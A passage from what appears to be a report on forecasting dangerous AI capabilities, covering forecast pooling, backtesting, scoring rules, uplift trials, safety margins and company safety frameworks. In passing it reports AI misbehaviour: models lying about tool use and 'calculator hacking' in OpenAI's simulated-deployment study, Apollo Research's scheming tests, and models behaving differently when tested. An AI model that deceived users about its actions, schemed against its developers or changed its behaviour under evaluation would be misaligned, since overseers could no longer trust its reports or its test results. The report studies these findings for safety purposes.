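In the invented example, the trend predicts 150, tau is 4 and the danger threshold is 158. Suppose the developer plans to use three times the compute that is usual for the release date. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 5 points, this adds 5 × log₁₀3 = 2.4 points to the prediction. Compute also explains some of the past scatter. If earlier models' compute varied around its own trend by a typical factor of 2.5, that accounts for 2 points of scatter, and tau falls to √(16 − 4) = 3.5. The panel agrees with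 this tau and gives a 20% chance of a jump of the size assumed earlier. A checkpoint then scores 158 on the same test as before.

| Evidence used | Chance above 158 |
|---|---|
| Trend only | 4% |
| Adding compute | 8% |
| Adding the panel's jump rate | 21% |
| Adding the checkpoint's score | 29% |

This arrangement doesn't prevent double counting by itself. If the panellists gave a 20% chance of a jump partly because they had heard about the larger training run, the forecast counts the compute twice. If they would have said 10% without knowing about the run, the third figure should be 15%. Here too, the organisers should ask only about what the equation leaves out. They should also collect the answers before the checkpoint's score arrives, or the forecast could count the score twice, as data and through the panel's answers.

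Repeated tests of a checkpoint cause a similar problem. If two results each have an error of 3 points and the errors are independent, their average has an error of 2.1 points. If the tests share most of their tasks and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 2.8 points, so the second test adds very little information.

### Keeping the forecasts separate

Sometimes a forecaster has only other people's finished forecasts and can't rebuild them as one model. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average, called a pool. With weight w on the first forecast, the linear pool averages the probabilities:

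p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂

For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead. Suppose a hierarchical model gives a 4% chance of exceeding a threshold and a panel gives 30%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 17% and the logarithmic pool 12%. If the hierarchical model gave 0.1%, the linear pool would still give 15%, but the logarithmic pool would give 2%. One very confident low forecast can thus almost cancel a warning from another forecast in a logarithmic pool. For a dangerous capability, the linear pool is safer unless there is good evidence that the forecaster's confidence is justified.

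A linear pool of two well-calibrated predictive distributions is too wide, according to a proof cited in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). The extra width may help when the forecasts are overconfident, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that the pool can remain overconfident if the overconfident experts also resemble one another. AI forecasters who have all studied the same trend are in this position. Averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool, as *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) explains. Other methods, such as the beta-transformed pool in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), correct the width of a linear pool, but they require estimating the correction from past forecasts, and there are few of these in AI.

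Forecasters can weight the forecasts equally or by past accuracy. Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast assign the highest probability to past results. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend it over Bayesian model averaging, which weights each statistical model by the probability that it is the true one. They consider model averaging flawed when none of the candidates is true, as is surely the case for AI progress.

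Suppose two methods both missed the last four generations by 2, 2, 2 and 12 points. The first method's forecasts had a standard deviation of 4 points and the second's had 10.

| | Stacking weight on the narrow method | Model-averaging weight on the narrow method |
|---|---|---|
| After three generations | 100% | 92% |
| After the fourth | 60% | 39% |
| After the same four misses four times over | 60% | 15% |

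With more data, model averaging moves towards using the wide method alone, although a mixture of the two methods predicts better than either. Stacking moves towards that mixture instead, but after three generations it had put no weight on the method that gave the fourth generation's result the highest probability. With a record this short, equal weights are a sensible default, and forecasters should be reluctant to drop a method just because no jump has happened yet.

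Weighting forecasts cannot correct for something they all leave out. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, makes the general point that a linear combination cannot reproduce a truth that arose in some other way. If two forecasts both ignore jumps and give chances of 4% and 5%, the pooled chance will be between 4% and 5%. A single model is therefore preferable where the forecaster can build one, because it can include a jump term that neither forecast had. The separate forecasts are still worth recording so that each can be scored later.

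### Holding out the future

A common way to test a statistical model is to leave out one result at a time and predict it from all the others. For a series in time this is too easy, because later results help to predict earlier ones. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe the alternative. The analyst fits the model to the first L observations, predicts the next one, adds it to the data and repeats. The overall score is

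Σ log p(yᵢ₊₁ | y₁, …, yᵢ), for i from L to N − 1

where N is the number of observations and each term is the log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. Higher is better. For 98 yearly measurements of the water level of Lake Huron, with L set to 20, leaving out the future gave a score of −93.5, while leaving out single years gave a flattering −88.9. In their simulations the flattery was worst for series with a trend, which AI capability certainly has.

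A test on AI models should hold out a whole generation at a time. To learn how well a method would have predicted GPT-5, the forecaster has to remove every score for GPT-5, its smaller versions, and all models released later by any developer. Epoch's search for an acceleration followed this chronological order. The test should also cover the same time span as the real forecast, because a method that predicts well one month ahead may do badly at the six months a developer needs to prepare safeguards.

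It is harder to hold out what the forecaster already knows. Someone who chooses a bent trend in 2026, knowing that reasoning models appeared in 2024, has used later information even if the model was fitted only to earlier data. Only freezing the forecast before the result exists rules this out. Freezing means publishing, with a date, the full predictive distribution, the data and code behind it, the test version, the elicitation budget and the scoring rule. The rival forecasts need freezing too, because otherwise an analyst can make a method look better by weakening them.

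### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Two common proper rules for yes-or-no events are

Brier score = (p − o)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both. (For a score on a continuous scale, the log of the density takes the place of the log of the probability.) The table shows three forecasts of whether a model will exceed a danger threshold.

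| Forecast | Brier, if it does | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it does | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 4% | 0.922 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 1.6 | 0.22 |

A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance that the model will exceed the threshold has an expected Brier score of 0.160 if they report 20% and 0.186 if they report 4%. The corresponding log scores are 0.50 and 0.68. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the model does exceed the threshold, the Brier score is nearly the same for a forecast of 0.1% as for one of 4%, but the log penalty is more than twice as large for the 0.1% forecast. This makes the log score better suited to rare and serious events, although a single forecast of 0% can make it infinite.

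Interval coverage is a simpler check. A method's 80% ranges should contain the result about 80% of the time, and for dangerous capabilities it helps to count results above the range separately. Ten forecasts are too few to judge coverage. A well-calibrated method will cover six or fewer of ten results 12% of the time, and a method whose "80%" ranges contain only 60% of results will cover eight or more 17% of the time. Coverage also doesn't measure the width of the ranges, since a range from zero to infinity always contains the result.

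Finally, any method should have to beat a naive forecast, such as the last model's score plus the average gain per generation. If the last six scores rose from 125 to 150, the average gain is 5 and the forecast is 155. Forecasters can use the naive method's past errors to give its forecast a range, so that the log score applies to it as well. For the frontier as a whole, the straight-line extrapolation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could serve as the baseline.

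### Why a few generations can't rank the methods

Showing that a trend line beats the naive forecast can take many forecasts. Suppose progress is steady, tau is 4, the test error is 3, and scores are available from six earlier generations. A trend line fitted to all six scores will typically miss the next one by 6.8 points, while the naive forecast, which uses only the first and last scores, will typically miss by 7.9. The trend line is better on average, but it will be closer only 59% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting its advantage in a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, an analyst would need about 190 independent forecasts if they counted which method came closer, or about 90 if they compared squared errors. Five developers who each released four models a year would take more than four years to provide 90.

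Those forecasts would not be independent either, because a jump can reach several developers at about the same time. The tests also overlap, with Costa finding that 73% of the quantitative results in the audit came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that this concentration left the audit with the equivalent of fewer than two equally represented sources. A method that predicts those results well may only be good at predicting METR's tasks.

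A change of test in the middle of the record makes backtesting even harder. For the seven systems measured on both versions of METR's suite, Costa estimated that a difference of one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. In a backtest that spans both versions, this stretching could look like faster progress. With seven shared systems, only a stretch of about 25% or more can be detected reliably. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems, if the noise stayed the same.

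Because backtests have so little statistical power here, a forecaster has to choose between methods mostly by how plausible their assumptions are. A backtest can still expose a very bad method, such as one whose 90% ranges miss the actual result half the time.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The largest published test of a safety forecast at a major AI developer concerns behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool, and OpenAI used these rates as its forecast. After release, the same graders measured the rates in real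 conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, built from conversations that had previously provoked misbehaviour, was right in seven. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that lying about tools would rise from 65 to 198 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 207. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2.

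The simulation did not, however, beat the naive forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average log score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed most, which are the ones a developer cares about, but nobody knows beforehand which those will be. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by reflecting that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

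The study also shows how difficult it is to freeze a forecast. The team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards they found two mistakes in the rival forecasts, one of which was a GPT-5.2 rate copied as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes weakened the case for their own method. To their credit, Williams and colleagues disclose all of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by the next round the simulation had changed so much that nobody could fairly check the forecasts for GPT-5.5. A frozen forecast is of little use unless the measuring procedure also stays the same or someone keeps the old one running alongside the new.

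The method has a more basic limit for dangerous capabilities, because it predicts how often a model does something in ordinary use, not what it can do. Few ChatGPT users ask for help breaking into a well-defended network, so a model could acquire that ability without any visible change in the simulation's results. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The simulation also needs a model nearly ready for release, which is too late to start building safeguards that take months.

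Behaviour and ability need separate forecasts, and test results alone are an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved safely less often in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. A forecaster who relied on those test results would have overestimated unsafe behaviour in real use, and the error for the next model may not be in the same direction.

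## From a predicted score to a judgment of danger

In the worked example, experts set the danger level at exactly 158. Real capability thresholds are much vaguer, and they describe what somebody could do with a model rather than how it did on a test. For a high-scoring model to cause harm, its ability has to carry over from the test to real conditions, a person usually has to use it effectively, and safeguards have to fail. Each of these steps adds uncertainty.

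Suppose the experts instead put the danger level at 158 with a standard deviation of 5 points. Before any test, the variance of the model's capability was 20, so the variance of the gap between the model and the danger level is 20 + 25 = 45. The chance that the model is dangerous rises from 4% to 12%.

| Danger level | Chance of danger before any test | Chance after the checkpoint scores 158 |
|---|---|---|
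| Exactly 158 | 4% | 16% |
| 158 ± 5 | 12% | 33% |
| 158 ± 10 | 23% | 40% |

The uncertainty raises the chance of danger because the forecast lies below the danger level; if the forecast lay above it, the same uncertainty would lower the chance. More testing of the model helps little. If further tests established that its capability was exactly 155.5, the 33% in the second row would fall only to 31%. Reducing it further requires finding out which scores correspond to which real abilities.

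Developers have often skipped this step in their reports. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complains that companies publish test results without explaining why those results imply safety. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on three biology tests, but OpenAI judged it to be just short of the High level without explaining why. Scores also depend on the rules of the test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

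### What AI models did for novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on this gap in biology is the trial whose result surprised Parry and colleagues' panel. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned the 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77). The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

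The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Yet leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

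Nine successes provide very little information, so the team decided after the trial to fit a hierarchical model to all five tasks. The model partially pooled the tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants.

| Estimate | Success with AI, relative to internet alone | 95% interval | Chance that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | |
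| Core tasks, partial pooling | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A new task of the same kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

Pooling roughly halved the width of the interval for the core tasks, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without pooling, that narrowing would have required almost four times as many participants. The estimated effect of AI also moved from slight harm to modest help, because the AI group had done better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. In a separate analysis of partial progress, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

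All this assumes that help with the easier tasks is informative about help with the harder ones, which there is some reason to doubt. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got technical details wrong in a harder task, where the AI group did no better than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The trial also pooled results across tasks but not across model generations, so it provides no estimate of how much the benefit would change with a new model.

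### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A large trial takes months, and developers release models more often than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a shortcut. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance with existing tools, and predict it from benchmark scores:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks, and the coefficients β come from past trials. A developer would use the formula for minor new versions and save human trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

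The regression has little data to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, of which five, all in biology, report uplift ratios. These five give nine ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, on different tasks with different scoring. Results vary even for the same model on the same kind of task. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, but a later Anthropic study gave 1.5. With nine ratios and nine benchmarks, the regression could match every past result exactly and still fail to predict new ones, so a forecaster would do better to combine the benchmarks into one capability score first.

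An invented example gives an idea of how many trials the method needs. Suppose the logarithm of uplift rises in a straight line with capability, models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a factor of 1.35), and each trial has an error of 0.3, about the same as the pooled biology result. The variance of the prediction for a new model is

0.3² + (0.3² + 0.3²)(1/n + d²/S)

where n is now the number of trials, d is the new model's distance from the average capability of the models already tried, and S is the sum of those models' own squared distances from that average. The table assumes that the past models are evenly spread from 140 to 170. It gives the factor by which the true uplift could be higher or lower than predicted, at 95% confidence.

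| Number of trials | New model at 165 | New model at 185 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

With nine trials, a predicted uplift of 2 for the model at 185 has a range from 0.7 to 5.9. That range includes no help and the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. Thirty trials the size of the biology one would need about 4,600 participants, and within the range of past models they would barely improve the prediction, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between models.

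Outside that range, the straight line is a guess. Uplift could level off if novices are limited by their manual skill, or rise steeply once a model can guide them through every step. The method is therefore least reliable for a new generation, which usually scores higher than all the models in past trials. Vaccaro and colleagues are right to propose the method only for minor versions.

Trial size also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the biology trial, a one-sided test needs roughly 45 people per group to detect a fivefold uplift that reliably, and roughly 440 to detect a doubling. Small groups also make the ratio U unreliable. If ten people work without AI and their true success rate is 6.6%, there is about a 50% chance that none succeed. U is then infinite, which Vaccaro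 and colleagues treat as a sign of a novel capability. Predicting the two groups' success rates separately, on the log-odds scale, would avoid the infinite ratio.

### Precursor tests as early warnings

Barnett and Thiergart doubted that precursor tests, which look for the milder abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, give reliable warning. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked this on Apollo's own tests. In May 2024, Apollo designed precursor tests of whether a model can reason about itself and about what other people know. In December, it published tests of scheming, in which a model has a goal that conflicts with its developers' or users' wishes and may deceive them to pursue it.

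The later comparison covered 22 models at three levels of difficulty, running every test 100 times on each model. The precursors' predictive power was low to medium, depending on the analysis. Easy versions were somewhat useful, but hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo Research also tried many pairs of cut-offs, looking for a precursor score that models always reached before they schemed at a given rate. The pairs that rarely missed a model were often trivial, with scheming cut-offs as high as 85%.

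Apollo Research describes the share of variation that the precursors explained (R²) as low. How high R² needs to be depends on how much error a forecaster can tolerate. The typical prediction error is √(1 − R²) times the original spread between models, so an R² of 0.25 makes the error only 13% smaller than the spread, and cutting it to half the spread takes an R² of 0.75. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an R² above 0.25 as a minimum for safe stand-in tasks. Their appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06 and makes the error 3% smaller than the spread. Neither standard is strict enough for a decision about severe harm.

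Two features of the tests probably explain much of the failure. Each hard precursor required one unexpected insight, such as noticing that a filter was altering the model's output, so even very capable models scored zero. The scheming tests measured willingness as well as ability. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, compared with 0.41 for scheming scores. Precursors might predict hacking scores better, because those scores depend less on willingness.

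Apollo Research calls this a small piece of evidence from one set of tests. It is still a good reason not to treat a low precursor score as proof of safety until a developer has shown that earlier models with low scores also lacked the dangerous ability. Tasks of increasing difficulty that models pass one after another should give more warning than a single hard puzzle.

### Why a 10% chance can be enough to act

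It can make sense for a developer to prepare for a model crossing a threshold even if it doesn't believe the model will. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent 80% of the $500 million of harm that using a dangerous model without them would cause. If there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected cost is $50 million without safeguards and $30 million with them, including $10 million of remaining expected harm.

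| | Model not dangerous (90%) | Model dangerous (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 20 | 120 | 30 |
| Don't prepare | 0 | 500 | 50 |

Preparing is cheaper even though it will be unnecessary nine times out of ten. In general, it pays when

p > cost of safeguards / (harm × share prevented)

which is 20/400 = 5% here. If the harm were $5 billion, the figure would be 0.5%. These break-even chances show which disagreements between forecasters matter. At 5%, the worked example's 4% would argue against preparing, and the 9.5% that includes a possible jump would argue for it. A dispute about whether the chance is 15% or 30% would change nothing.

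Precaution can delay work and make it more expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It was responding to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra. With Astra, OpenAI acted on 7 August and confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Acting on "cannot rule out" let it respond more than three weeks sooner than if it had waited for confirmation, though one success doesn't prove the rule right.

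However, "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so a developer could apply it to a 1% chance or a 30% one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The scores cover only the content of the policies and don't measure what companies do. But if a company hasn't set a limit on acceptable risk, an outsider can't tell whether a 10% forecast should have led it to act.

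### Safety margins and the time between tests

Developers test at intervals, so a model that passes today may have a dangerous successor before the next test. A safety margin puts the alarm below the danger level to allow for this. Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year and tests are six months apart. The expected gain is 7 points. If the gain has a standard deviation of 4 and the test error is 3, the combined standard deviation is 5. To keep the chance of an undetected crossing at 5% for a model that scores just below the alarm, the margin has to be

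7 + 1.645 × 5 = 15.2 points

For a danger level of 158, the alarm would go off at about 143, roughly 13 months before the trend reaches 158. Testing every three months would reduce the margin only to 11.7 points if the spread stayed the same, because more than half of the margin covers surprises. With testing every six months, adding a 10% chance of a jump of the size assumed earlier raises the margin to about 19 points. A 5-point uncertainty about the danger level has nearly the same effect.

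Anthropic's early policy had a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. This account is still on the company's policy page, along with the warning that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" (Anthropic, 2026). The company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect capabilities.

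Under the same revision, Anthropic would retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements made since the main training. The time limit had been three months, but that had led staff to prioritize testing often over testing well.

Unlike a calendar limit, a compute trigger adapts to the pace of progress. In an illustration from the current policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold and takes 7.6 months to quadruple. At that rate, a six-month limit would take effect first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would quadruple in 3.8 months and the compute trigger would take effect first. But effective compute is hard to measure when reinforcement learning improves some abilities far more than others. Using both triggers, as the 2024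 policy did, guards against a failure of either.

### Forecasting in company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, requires a risk report every three to six months and extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those already covered. It does not require a probability that the next model will cross a threshold, but one of its thresholds depends on a forecast. Anthropic will consider AI research to be automated if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace that was sustained, without much help from AI, over at least three model generations. To apply that test, staff must estimate a trend across generations and decide what counts as a departure from it.

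Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the margin calculation above. It sets "alert thresholds" to give warning when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert. The framework doesn't state the size of the buffer or what chance of a miss it should allow, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is adequate.

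OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and this requirement is hard to meet without some expectation of what the model will be able to do.

The most explicit requirements are in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies. A developer that adopted it would have to use scaling laws to estimate how much compute would take a model past each threshold, and regularly send its chief executive forecasts of when that might happen. Once its models were close to the frontier, it would also have to make a case before each increase in scale that the next model would stay below any threshold it wasn't ready for, and get a third party to approve that case.

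The European Union's code of practice creates a continuing need for such forecasts. It requires a developer to define at least one risk tier that its model has not yet reached (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025), so there will always be a next tier to forecast.

In recent system cards, the reports published with new models, developers mostly judge the model at hand. Anthropic's slope-ratio test is a partial exception because it compares a new model with the trend. In its cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

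### How long a judgment of low risk lasts

Safety arguments often depend on what a model can't do. Anthropic accepts that an early safety case about sabotage by its own models may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects a developer to add other support, such as internal monitoring and evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive.

A judgment on those grounds holds only while models still have those limits. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 3.5 to 7 points in the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports, so newer models could reduce any margin before the next report. Anyone who relies on the judgment needs a forecast across generations of when models will be able to do what they can't do now.

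Apollo Research recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. Direct tests are better evidence about a finished model than forecasts are, and a few days of testing revealed more about Astra than any trend had. Forecasting is still useful because tests can't measure a model that doesn't exist yet, and safeguards may take longer to build than the time between the test and the planned release. Some of the most informative tests are also slow. The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

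Even a developer that would never release a dangerous model without safeguards can put a dollar value on that extra time. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million and take six months to build, the decisive test comes one month before the planned release, and each month of delay costs $40 million. Starting early costs $20 million whatever the test result. Waiting for the test costs nothing if the model proves safe, but $220 million if it doesn't, because the developer must then pay for the safeguards and five months of delay. Starting early is cheaper on average whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is above about 9%.
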